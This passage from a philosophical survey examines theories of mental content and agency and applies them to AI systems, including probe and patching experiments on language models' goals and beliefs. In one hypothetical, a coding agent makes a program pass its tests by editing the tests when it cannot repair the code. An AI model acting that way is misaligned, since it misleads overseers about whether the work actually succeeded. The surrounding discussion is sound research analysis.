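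Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how far Millikan's and Neander's theories can diverge. A mutation gives these imaginary colour-blind animals a brain state that responds to red and that they enjoy. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favoured the state only because it kept the kimu away from the snorf. Millikan accepts that the state represents a place with fewer snorf, even though a kimu that saw a red flag among a crowd of snorf would eagerly approach it. Neander's theory implies that the state represents red.

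The same may be true of a trained network. Suppose the chess feature responds to a coarse pattern, and training strengthened it because the pattern often accompanied a threat of checkmate. On Millikan's theory, the feature is about the threat, and a third of its responses are false. On Neander's, it is about the pattern, and perhaps none of its responses are false. The content Neander assigns is more useful for predicting how the network will play in unusual positions, because it specifies what activates the feature, while the content Millikan assigns helps explain why the feature exists.

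Frances Egan, commenting on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, doubts that any theory based on information or selection can pick out contents as precise as the ones people attribute to thoughts. Bergman (2021) accepts that what the frog represents is somewhat indeterminate and compares this to vagueness, but thinks there are good reasons to believe human beliefs aren't indeterminate in the same way.

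### Structure that a system exploits

A map represents a town partly because distances on the map mirror distances in the town. Artiga (2026) describes a popular view that a mechanism is a clear case of representation because it uses such a structural correspondence, and lists ten works that defend versions of this view. The correspondence isn't sufficient by itself, since a photograph of one identical twin resembles the other just as closely but represents only the first.

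Shea adds that the system must bring about some outcome across varied inputs and circumstances. Natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's survival must also have stabilised this behaviour. The content of an internal state is whatever correlation or structural correspondence best explains how the behaviour came to succeed. For the frog, the relevant relation is probably a correlation with food, so its internal state would misrepresent the pellet.

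Rupert (2021) illustrates Shea's theory with people who learn to sort two kinds of image. During training, units between the input and the response come to correlate with particular images. The correlation leads to correct answers, and the rewards for those answers entrench the method, so the units represent the images. Something similar could be true of the chess network. A single direction has little structure, but its values across the 64 squares could mirror the layout of the board, and this correspondence would count as representation if it explained how training produced good moves.

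Rupert objects that the theory makes content depend on success. Under the theory, a creature whose behaviour hasn't yet stabilised has no representations, which implies that a network represents nothing at the start of training and must acquire content later. He also argues that cognitive scientists use representations to explain behaviour that neither succeeds nor fails. For example, someone who has seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it is more likely to write "lamp" when listing furniture.

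### Interpreting the whole system

In Davidson's and David Lewis's accounts, an interpreter assigns a system's beliefs and desires, and the meanings of any words it uses, all at once, choosing the assignment that makes the best overall sense of the system. Davidson's interpreter assumes that a speaker is mostly consistent and right. Lewis held that the beliefs should fit the person's evidence and the desires should make their behaviour reasonable. He later added a preference for natural categories, which favours "fly" over a contrived category such as "fly before 2030 and pellet afterwards".

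An interpreter who thinks the frog wants food will say it mistook the pellet for a fly, while one who thinks it wants to swallow small dark moving things will find no mistake. The frog's behaviour is too simple to favour either interpretation. Davidson held that belief requires language, so he wouldn't have attributed beliefs to a frog.

On this approach, a direction in a network has content only through its role in the whole network. Suppose the best interpretation of the chess network includes a belief that the queen threatens checkmate. If the direction affects the choice of moves as that belief would, it is about the threat. Finding the best interpretation requires standards such as Davidson's principle of charity, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed we cannot avoid.

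### Information that a system needs to survive

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define **semantic information** as a correlation between a system and its environment that the system needs in order to keep existing. The definition applies to any physical system, whatever its history.

Let $X_0$ and $Y_0$ be the initial states of the system and its environment. Their mutual information $I(X_0;Y_0)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The system's viability $V$ at a later time $\tau$ measures how well it has maintained its own existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy for this, which falls as the system becomes more disordered.

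They then ask what would happen if the system knew less. A function $\phi$ merges some states of the environment, and the system keeps only the information that survives the merging. The amount of semantic information is

$$\mathcal S=\min_\phi I(X_0;\phi(Y_0))\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(\hat p^{\,\phi}_{X_\tau})=V(p_{X_\tau}),$$

where $p_{X_\tau}$ gives the actual probabilities of the system's later states and $\hat p^{\,\phi}_{X_\tau}$ gives those after the merging. This is the least information that would let the system survive as well as it does now.

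In their example, food is in one of five places in a row, each equally likely. The agent starts in the third place, knows where the food is, and can eat anything at most one place away. It has $\log_2 5\approx 2.32$ bits of information. But if the food is in the second, third or fourth place, the agent can eat it immediately, so the differences between these places don't matter. Merging them leaves three possibilities, with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and

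$$\mathcal S=\tfrac25\log_2 5+\tfrac35\log_2\tfrac53\approx 1.37\text{ bits}.$$

Removing all the information at once gives a rougher test. If someone swaps rocks between fields, the rocks crumble no faster, so they have very little semantic information. A bird that remembers where it hid its food has more, because it is more likely to die if someone moves it to another forest.

In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023), Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues applied the definition to a simulated forager whose sensor gives the direction of nearby food. They added noise to the sensor and measured how long the forager lived. Small errors made almost no difference, but beyond a threshold its expected lifetime fell sharply. This is plausible because the forager only has to pass near food to collect it. If it detects food ten metres away and collects anything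 within a metre of its path, its heading can be off by up to about 5.7 degrees.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a system misrepresents the world when its information reduces its chances of survival. Their example is a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims the other way. But the bacterium has located the food correctly, and only its response is wrong. Ordinary errors are harder for their account to handle, because they define a state's content as a probability distribution over the environments that occur with it, after removing irrelevant correlations. If pellets cause 5% of the frog's signals, the signal's content includes a 5% chance of a pellet, so no single pellet makes it false.

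If an experimenter scrambled the chess feature, the network would play worse, but the file that stores the network would last just as long. The feature therefore carries no semantic information over a single game. It might carry some over several years if developers delete networks that lose. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their measure depends on the chosen timescale and on where the observer draws the system's boundary. They suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more it qualifies as an autonomous agent. This definition doesn't require identifying any internal representations.

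### What a representation does

William Ramsey argued in 2007 that philosophers have spent too much effort on what representations are about and too little on what makes something a representation. His **job description challenge** is to explain what a state does in a system by being a representation. Responding reliably to something isn't enough, since the immune system responds reliably to infections but doesn't have the job of representing them. By this standard, the frog's signal may be just a switch between eye and tongue, with no content to dispute. Ramsey counts the parts of a model or simulation as representations when a system reasons with them in place of the things they stand for. Other philosophers think he dismisses detectors like the frog's too quickly.

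Most responses to the challenge concern states that describe the world. Ward's *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (2026) extends it to states that direct behaviour, including goals. Some of these states are only triggers, which reliably produce one behaviour. For example, a motor neuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract, but Ward denies that it represents a command to contract.

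In Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must make a specific causal contribution to an outcome, which means roughly that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. The brain states that keep a person balanced contribute to throwing a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because their contribution isn't specific to it. Second, the state must be able to bring the outcome about through different behaviours. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner may go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, and the intention explains why these different actions lead to the same result.

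The setting on a simple thermostat is probably a trigger, since it can affect the temperature only by switching the heater. The memory of Flint's ball-moving robot is more likely to represent a goal, because a small change to it redirects the robot, which can get the ball to its target in more than one way. Researchers could similarly test a direction in a coding agent by increasing its value and changing the circumstances. If the agent then gets a program to pass its tests by repairing the program where it can and editing the tests where it can't, the direction may represent a goal. If the agent types the same command every time, the direction is a trigger.

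This test depends on what counts as a different behaviour. If pumping blood at 80 beats a minute and pumping it at 90 are different behaviours, the heart might qualify as a representation. Ward considers letting the purpose of the explanation determine which differences matter, but the same state might then be a representation in one explanation and not in another. Ward also considers counting two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently, but warns that this may be circular.

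Even if the direction in the coding agent represents an outcome, it may be unclear which one, because passing the tests may also please the user and, during training, earn a reward. David Papineau's theory of desire faces the same difficulty. In his theory, the content of a desire is the effect it has the function of producing, but a desire for food leads to eating, nourishment and survival, and selection favoured all of these. He later proposed that only the most immediate effect specific to the desire counts. Critics doubt that this removes the ambiguity.

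### Agents, users and purposes in the theories

Some of these theories already use a notion that a definition of agency might be expected to explain.

| Theory | Is the pellet an error? | Notion the theory already uses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple causation | No | None |
| Dretske | Only if the signal's function is to indicate flies or food | Purpose |
| Fodor | No | None |
| Millikan | Yes | Purpose, and a user within the system |
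| Neander | No | Purpose |
| Shea | Probably | Purpose, as success at a task |
| Davidson and Lewis | Depends on what the frog wants | A rational agent |
| Kolchinsky and Wolpert | No | Survival, in place of a purpose |
| Ward | Not applicable, since the account concerns goals | An outcome, and in one version a user |

"Purpose" here means a function that a state acquired through selection, learning or design. No one has to intend it, because natural selection can produce functions without an agent. Millikan's user can be as simple as the mechanism that moves the frog's tongue. Davidson and Lewis assume much more, since their interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires of a rational agent from the start.

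### Swampman and copied weights

In 1987 Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide and happen to form an exact duplicate of him, called Swampman. Davidson's friends talk to Swampman and notice nothing odd. But no selection, learning or design produced the states in Swampman's head, so on a historical theory such as Millikan's or Neander's, those states aren't about anything. Most people find this hard to believe. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition avoids this conclusion because it depends only on how a system and its environment behave from now on.

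Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken, as was the natural assumption in 1700 that water could exist without H₂O. Papineau says that teleosemantics describes what beliefs are in the actual world, so an imaginary exception doesn't refute it. Bence Nanay drops the appeal to history and defines a trait's function by what it would contribute to the organism's fitness, a definition critics have attacked on other grounds.

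A historical theory can give the states of a copied model the same contents as the original's, just as a child's heart has the same function as a parent's. The copy has its weights because the original had them, and the original had them because they worked in training. This makes the copy different from Swampman, since Davidson stipulates that Swampman resembles him by pure coincidence and not through copying.

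If an engineer works out by hand which weights will make a small network detect knights, the state that detects them has a function by design. As Rupert explains, Shea accepts functions of this kind but mostly sets them aside, because the state would then get its meaning from an agent whose intentions already have content.

If an engineer typed in random numbers and happened to produce a copy of a trained network, the copy would be a real Swampman. This won't happen with a network of any practical size, since even a million 16-bit weights have $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. More realistically, a researcher might artificially activate the chess network's knight feature for an empty square. If the later layers then respond as though a knight were there, this can count as an error under a historical theory, because the feature got its function from training and not from the researcher.

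Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who hopes to define meaning and agency together, distinguishes two senses of "optimised" in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*. A state is historically optimised to match the world if some process shaped it to do so. It is structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming that it matches the world. Swampman's thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense, as is a cloud of gas whose atoms briefly spell "1+1=2". Demski accepts that if structural optimisation gives Swampman's thoughts meaning, it must give the gas meaning too. James Diacoumis replied that Swampman has mechanisms that produce and use his states, while the gas has none. Demski also suggests that Swampman's thoughts might soon become historically optimised, as his brain corrects them against what he sees.

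A trained network and its accidental duplicate would behave identically in every situation, so the difference between them wouldn't matter to someone who knew the weights and could calculate everything that follows from them. Analysts usually have only a limited set of inputs and a few directions they can interpret. Knowing what training rewarded then helps them predict when a direction will be active, whether or not training also gives the direction its content.

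## Agents as systems with internal goals and beliefs

A realist definition of agency requires a system to have internal states that encode goals and beliefs, regardless of how it behaves. Two systems that act alike in every situation can therefore differ in agency if, for example, one looks up each move in a stored table and the other works it out from a map of its surroundings. Several philosophers have proposed such definitions with AI systems in mind.

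### The internal states each definition requires

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares two ways of training a network. In supervised learning, training compares each output with a correct answer, as when a network learns to label photographs. In reinforcement learning, an output can also bring a later benefit by changing what the system receives next, as when a chess player gives up a knight to reach a winning position. Both kinds of system learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs, so both meet Dretske's criteria for agency. But Butlin counts only the reinforcement learners as agents, because only their training is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning its value as a step towards something else.

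The chess network without search is a difficult case for this view, because it learned to imitate a search, which is supervised learning. But the search took later moves into account, so the network's choices reflect instrumental value. Language models also start with supervised learning, but developers often train them further with reinforcement learning. A coding agent that practised tasks with many steps in this way would probably count as an agent under this view.

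Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, describes a more demanding kind of agency, found in reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search through the possible results of their actions. These systems represent which states follow from which actions and how valuable those states are, and they use both to choose an action. Butlin thinks it is reasonable to say that they act for reasons.

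Dung (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, disagrees about what counts as a reason for action. The part of the brain that controls movement calculates the results of possible movements, but a person can't reflect on these calculations, and Dung doesn't want them to count as reasons. He describes agency by a profile of five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, planning and intentionality. The lowest level of goal-directedness follows Dennett and requires no particular internal states. A higher level requires goal-directed control, in which the system separately represents how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them. Under habitual control, the system has learned only which actions tend to have good results.

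Psychologists can distinguish goal-directed control from habit by making a reward less attractive. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar. Experimenters then pair sugar with illness, away from the lever, and later let the rat press again without giving it any sugar. A rat with goal-directed control immediately presses less because it no longer wants the sugar, while a rat with a habit keeps pressing. Similarly, a chess program that searches would change its play at once if told to avoid checkmating its opponent, but the network without search would not.

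The highest of Dung's dimensions, intentionality, requires beliefs. He adopts Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak's account of belief, which requires a system's information to be separate enough from its motivations to serve different ones, to have parts that represent things such as objects or properties, and to change in response to new evidence. To be an intentional agent, the system should also be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Dung considers these abilities sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

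Long and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, ask which AI systems might deserve moral consideration for their own sake. They define robust agency as the ability to pursue goals by means of particular cognitive states and processes, and distinguish three levels:

- An intentional agent has states that represent what is the case, what ought to be the case and what to do, and these states work together to turn perception into behaviour.
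- A reflective agent can also form beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires, and accept or reject them.
- A rational agent can also consider whether its beliefs, desires and actions are justified, and adopt principles of conduct.

Long and colleagues say that the states of an intentional agent must work together "in the right kind of way", which does not solve Davidson's problem of the climber who lets go out of nervousness. They also note a disagreement about whether states that play the role of beliefs and desires are enough, or whether it must feel like something to have them. On the second view, showing that a system is an intentional agent would require first showing that it is conscious.

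### Shea's argument for coherence

Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that definitions like these usually omit a requirement that behavioural definitions include automatically.

To attribute a goal to a system on the basis of its behaviour, an observer needs a pattern in which the system keeps promoting some outcome. A system that regularly undid its own work would show no such pattern, so the observer would have no reason to attribute the goal. Shea calls this behavioural pursuit of an outcome outcome-directedness. Any system that has it must be somewhat coherent.

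A realist attributes goals differently because, on most of the theories of content in the previous section, a state can get its content from its own causes or history, whatever other states the system has. A system could therefore have two real goals that constantly work against each other and still calculate very well how to achieve each one. Realist definitions allow this because they mainly describe what kinds of states a system has and how it calculates with them.

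Shea's *Representation and Agency* gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants food but also wants friends to think well of them. To achieve much of either goal, the person has to weigh the two in a fairly stable way. Someone who keeps changing which goal they sacrifice for the other may end up with little of both, however well they plan each action. This risk grows as a system gets better at choosing and controlling its behaviour, because it then has more ways to undermine one action with another.

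Shea concludes that a realist definition should also consider how a system keeps its goals consistent. He treats this as a dimension of agency, so a system can have more or less of it. A strict threshold would be hard to defend, because substantial incoherence is normal in people. At least one recent definition mentions coherence explicitly. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) require an agent's actions to be grounded in beliefs and desires and to be "normatively coherent", given its world model.

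### Two goals without a stable exchange rate

Suppose that an AI system runs an office and has two goals, to save money and to save staff time. It chooses whatever gives the highest value of

$$U=m+wh,$$

where $m$ is the money saved in pounds, $h$ is the number of hours saved, and $w$ is how many pounds an hour is worth. In the morning, $w$ is 80, and the system pays a courier £60 to save an hour of staff time. By the afternoon, $w$ has drifted to 10. The system now cancels a cleaning service, which saves £20 but costs an hour of staff time.

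Each decision is correct by the system's standard at the time. The first gains $80-60=20$ and the second gains $20-10=10$. But by the end of the day, the office has saved no staff time and is £40 poorer. No fixed value of $w$ justifies both decisions, because the first requires an hour to be worth at least £60 and the second at most £20.

This system has goal-directed control in Dung's sense, since it represents the value of outcomes and calculates which actions lead to them. But it lacks what Shea requires, which is something that keeps the exchange rate steady. Reinforcement learning could provide this. If training rewarded the system with $m+40h$, both decisions would lose 20 points, and training would discourage them. A language model that receives its goals in a prompt may have no such guidance, because users rarely state how much of one goal to give up for another.

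One could object that the office system is still an agent, only a bad one, and for practical purposes this objection has some force. Anyone who tried to stop the morning payment would face a system that plans competently to make it, and the change in its goals that afternoon would come too late to help. Shea can accept this because he treats coherence as a matter of degree. Coherence may also matter for deciding how many agents there are. If the morning and afternoon goals never influenced each other, it might be more accurate to describe two agents that share a machine.

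A behavioural definition requires coherence only if it excludes or penalises goals such as losing exactly £40 a day. Otherwise, by McGregor and colleagues' theorem about deterministic policies, an observer could say that the office system wants to lose that amount and does so efficiently.

A realist also has to settle what an internal state is about before testing the system for coherence. Suppose the office has a noon deadline, so staff time is worth £80 an hour in the morning and £10 in the afternoon. Both decisions are then sensible, and the system's behaviour is coherent. Whether it undermines its own goal depends on whether the relevant internal state refers to staff time in general or to staff time at its current value to the office. Choosing the content that makes the system look most coherent would return to the instrumentalist's method. A reader commenting on Shea's summary made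 the related point that if contents don't depend on one another, a realist has to explain how the whole system of representations comes to be coherent.

The coherence of language models' goals is partly an empirical question. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers are wrong to assume that agents built on language models can keep coherent goals across contexts. They say that these agents inherit the models' problems, such as making up facts and being vulnerable to manipulative prompts, and that adding memory and tools doesn't remove these problems.

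### A language model's goals and beliefs in a grid

In the grid experiment from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B had to move to a goal square one step at a time by the shortest route. The grids were between 7 and 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model received the whole grid as text.

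The model chose a best move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, didn't significantly change the model's performance. This is what one would expect if the model responds to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

The model had more trouble with keys. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. When a grid offered two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

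The researchers suggest that training on text in which keys help players progress in games may conflict with the goal in the prompt. If so, the model has something like a second goal and trades it off unstably against the first. But a habit of moving towards keys would produce the same behaviour without any state that represents the key as worth having. The researchers could test for such a state by stating in the prompt that collecting a key ends the game in failure. A goal-directed system should then avoid keys, although a model that avoided them might simply be following the new instruction.

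The researchers trained probes on the model's activations to find out how it represented the grid. They used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began writing out its reasoning. Each probe estimated whether each square contained a wall, open floor, the goal or the model's own position. A probe with a hidden layer identified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on grids 11 squares wide. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, identified 39.1% on those grids. The hidden-layer probe usually found the goal, but it often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too and was poor at finding walls. On average, its best estimate of the goal's or the model's position was less than two steps from the correct square.

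The probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% when the researchers used activations from after the model's reasoning. A second type of probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time after reasoning, compared with 42% before. The researchers think that reasoning shifts the activations from encoding the grid's layout towards encoding the choice of an action. Before reasoning, the second probe could also predict the next five moves without an error in 7% of cases. Random guessing would do this about once in a thousand attempts, but that is a weak baseline, because guessing five moves in the same direction would often be right on an open floor.

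### Where behaviour and the decoded map came apart

The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the real grid and the best moves on the decoded map.

| Width of grid | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
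| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the model's mistakes would have been the best moves if the decoded map had been accurate. The researchers conclude that inaccurate or vague representations explain a substantial part of its failures, and that these failures therefore don't show a lack of goal-directedness.

Some of this agreement could be due to chance. On an open floor, two of the four moves are often equally good, so even an unrelated map would make many mistakes look reasonable. In a maze without loops, only one move is best, and a map that pointed in a random direction would match about a quarter of the mistakes. The decoded maps matched 37% of the mistakes in mazes and over 80% on grids with few walls. One could measure the effect of chance by repeating the comparison with maps decoded from different grids.

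The opposite disagreement, in which a move is wrong on the decoded map but right on the real grid, is more troubling. On the smallest grids, 87% of the moves that were wrong on the map were right on the real grid. Combined with the table's figures, this means that roughly 86 of every 1,000 moves were best only on the real grid and 13 were best only on the map. If the map showed what the model believed, it would be strange for moves that contradicted those beliefs to be so frequent and usually right. More likely, the model had better information than the probe could extract. On the largest grids, the two counts were about equal, at roughly 130 per 1,000 moves each.

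The researchers attribute part of the gap to choosing one square each for the goal and the model's position, even when the probe was uncertain. When they allowed several candidate squares, the maps explained more of the moves than the real grid did. They take this as evidence that the model plans with an uncertain picture of the grid. However, adding candidates makes it easier for any move to count as best, so the improvement is partly automatic.

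The researchers also changed the activations directly, using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They copied activations from a run in which the goal or the model's position was different. If those activations carry the belief that guides the next move, the move should change. Patching one layer at a time didn't change the move in any of 456 runs. Patching all the layers together did, but only at the text of the grid or immediately before the model's answer. These results are weaker evidence of a map, because replacing everything the model has computed about the grid's text is much like showing it a different grid, and replacing everything just before the answer may simply replace the decision.

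The experiment found readable information about the grid in the model's representations at the end of the prompt, but changing that information there had no effect on the model's behaviour. This is possibly because the model can still use the original text of the grid while it reasons, so it doesn't need the rough summary in those representations. The researchers say they haven't established a causal link between the representations and the behaviour.

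Beliefs should matter more when part of the grid is hidden, because the system then has to remember what it has seen. The researchers tried a version with fog, where the model could see only about three squares around it and squares stayed visible once seen. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a frontier model, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes, and seldom reasoned about its earlier moves. The researchers left this version for later work, so the experiment hasn't yet tested beliefs where they would be most useful. Stronger models have appeared since and may not make these mistakes.

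### Separating goals from abilities

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI with their method for separating weak motivation from weak ability. On four main tasks, they found that most models were not fully goal-directed, meaning they didn't fully use their capabilities to pursue the given goal.

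For example, suppose a model performs each of four steps correctly 95% of the time when it does them separately. It should then succeed about $0.95^4=81\%$ of the time on a task that combines all four. If it succeeds only half the time, this approach treats the shortfall as a lack of goal-directedness. But a model that succeeds half the time because it is bad at the individual steps could still be fully goal-directed.

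Everitt and colleagues' approach improves on judging a model by its success alone, and it doesn't require access to the model's internal states. But combining the steps may require an ability that the separate tests don't measure, such as keeping track of intermediate results. A model might also stop early because it falsely believes it has finished. The behavioural test alone can't distinguish this from a weak commitment to the goal, so the approach would be more informative if a researcher could also read the model's beliefs about its progress.

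### What a successful probe shows

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that probes provide direct evidence of representation under theories that equate representing something with carrying information about it. Its main example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The training data didn't include the board, but probes can recover the state of each square from the network's activations.

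The beliefs attributed to a system depend on how powerful the probe is. Baker and colleagues discuss the common assumption that information is in a usable format only if a linear probe can extract it. On that assumption, the best linear probe's mistakes could count as the system's own misrepresentations. The model in the grid experiment would then be wrong about most of the squares on 11-wide grids, which is hard to reconcile with its choosing a best move 84% of the time. Using a more powerful probe makes the attributed beliefs more accurate, but a powerful enough probe could compute things that the model never does.

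To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activations to indicate a different board, and the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. The evidence that Othello-GPT uses its decoded board is therefore much stronger than the evidence that GPT-OSS-20B uses its decoded map.

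Even this evidence doesn't determine what the activations refer to. Suppose someone invents a card game in which each card is named after a square and the legal sequences of play are exactly those of Othello. The same training on records of the card game would produce the same network. The probe and the intervention would work equally well whether the researcher described the results in terms of discs or cards. Under a theory that bases representation on a network's history, one network could represent discs and the other cards. Alternatively, both might represent only patterns in the sequences, because training rewarded only the prediction of those patterns.

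### When a decoded state counts as a belief

In *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding proposes that a system's activations must do more than carry information about a property to represent it. The system must also use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) makes two objections to Harding's criteria for representation. The first is that Harding ties the criteria to a task, so the same activations may represent a property in one task and not in another. This makes it harder to explain several abilities by a single representation. The second is to the criterion of misrepresentation, which Harding includes because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. The paper argues that neither explains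 anything by itself, so a test for representation needn't include the possibility of error. This seems right for a practical test, but anyone who calls a particular state a false belief still has to explain what makes it false.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are interested specifically in beliefs. With a person, one can offer a dollar if one statement is true or a dollar if another is, and infer which statement the person thinks more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and alter every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine the model's output. They propose four requirements, which a state can meet to different degrees:

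- **Accuracy:** the state should mostly be right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logic and probability, and give the same answer when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding should work for different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- **Use:** the state should guide what the model does.

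A probe can classify sentences as true or false accurately without detecting truth itself. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that accurately distinguished true sentences from false ones. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences with negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

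Researchers can easily add negations to the test sentences, but other alternatives to truth are harder to rule out. A state that marks sentences as widely believed, or as true and easy to check online, would also be accurate on most of the settled facts available for testing, and it might be coherent too. Testing on a refuted popular myth could separate truth from majority opinion, but not from what scientists accept. This is the disjunction problem again, and better test sentences can reduce it but not remove it.

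The accuracy requirement also excludes some models that seem to have beliefs. A model trained entirely on careful lies might form beliefs that were reasonable given its evidence but almost all false. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that one could require reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but they prefer accuracy because it is much easier to test and because true beliefs help explain why models succeed. They acknowledge choosing requirements partly for their usefulness to researchers. Uniformity in particular may reflect the researcher's convenience more than a feature of the model. A network that stored truth in one direction for geography and in the opposite direction for arithmetic would fail this requirement, even if its later layers accounted for the difference and used the information without trouble.

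The grid experiment only partly met these requirements. The decoded map was moderately accurate, and one probe worked for grids of every size. But the map often contained several goal squares when the prompt showed only one, so it wasn't very coherent. The patching experiments also didn't show that the model used the map.

Testing whether a system uses a belief takes some care, because a trained reflex can look the same, as with the model that summarised loan applications. Smith and colleagues also give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

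These requirements all concern beliefs, but a realist definition of agency also requires goals. The probe in the grid experiment located the goal square, but representing the square's location isn't the same as having the goal of reaching it. A model prompted to avoid the square would need the same map but would move away from the square. A state that represented the goal itself would have to differ between the two prompts. It would also have to meet a test such as Ward's for directive representation, so that changing the state would make the model move towards or away from the square by whatever route the walls allowed.

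## Whether competent behaviour requires a model of the world

Researchers can use probes to look for a model of the world inside a system. Several have instead tried to prove that any system that does well enough at its task must have one. If they are right, a definition of agency based only on success or adaptation could still imply that agents have representations, and stating the definition would not require a theory of reference.

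### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) aimed to show that both the brain and engineers who regulate something like airport traffic must make models.

In their set-up, a system produces events $S$ with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds with events $R$, according to probabilities $p(R\mid S)$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z=\psi(R,S)$. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy $H(Z)$ as low as possible, so that outcomes vary as little as they can. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping

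$$h:S\to R.$$

In other words, it always does the same thing when the system is in the same state.

Suppose a regulator heats a room on some cold days but not others, so the room ends up warm on 80% of all days and cold on the rest. The entropy of the outcome is 0.72 bits. Heating on every cold day would reduce it to zero, so this regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator can choose at random only among responses that lead to the same outcome, and always choosing the same one of these makes it simpler without changing the outcome.

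Conant and Ashby call the simplest optimal regulators models because their actions are a function of the system's state. But the function can be constant. A rock that blocks a pipe responds the same way to every water pressure and keeps the flow at zero, so it is one of these regulators and therefore a "model" of the water. Conant and Ashby also concede that some optimal regulators aren't models, though they regard these as unnecessarily complex. They judge a regulator by how low the entropy of its outcomes is, which measures how consistent the outcomes are, whether or not they are good. A device that always leaves the room at 5 °C does as well as one that always leaves it at 20 °C.

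*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that the proof also gives the regulator direct access to the system's state. A regulator that copied that state to its output would count as a model without inferring anything. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* similarly concludes that the theorem is correct but trivial.

### What a regulator has to remember

Wentworth first changes the set-up so that the regulator receives only an observation $x$, such as a thermometer reading, and maximises expected utility. Two observations that give the same probabilities $P(S\mid x)$ pose the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. It behaves as if it had worked out the probabilities and then discarded the observation. But it could map the reading directly to a response without computing the probabilities, so this still doesn't show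 that it contains a model.

Wentworth's main result concerns a regulator that receives $x$, keeps a summary $m$, and later receives a second observation $y$ that determines which decision problem it faces. It must then choose using only $m$ and $y$.

For example, suppose a mouse sees a clue that the cheese is on the right with probability $p$, and learns only later how big the piece would be on each side. If the sizes are always equal, the mouse only has to remember whether $p$ is above one half. If the piece on the left would be three times as big, the mouse should go right only if $p$ is above three quarters. When every ratio of sizes is possible, any two values of $p$ call for different choices at some ratio, so the mouse has to remember $p$ itself.

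Wentworth proves that $m$ corresponds one-to-one to the probabilities $P(S\mid x)$ under four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in more than one stage, and the regulator has to keep the earlier part until it decides.
- The later information can pose enough different decision problems to make any difference in the probabilities matter.
- The regulator stores as little information as it can while still deciding optimally.

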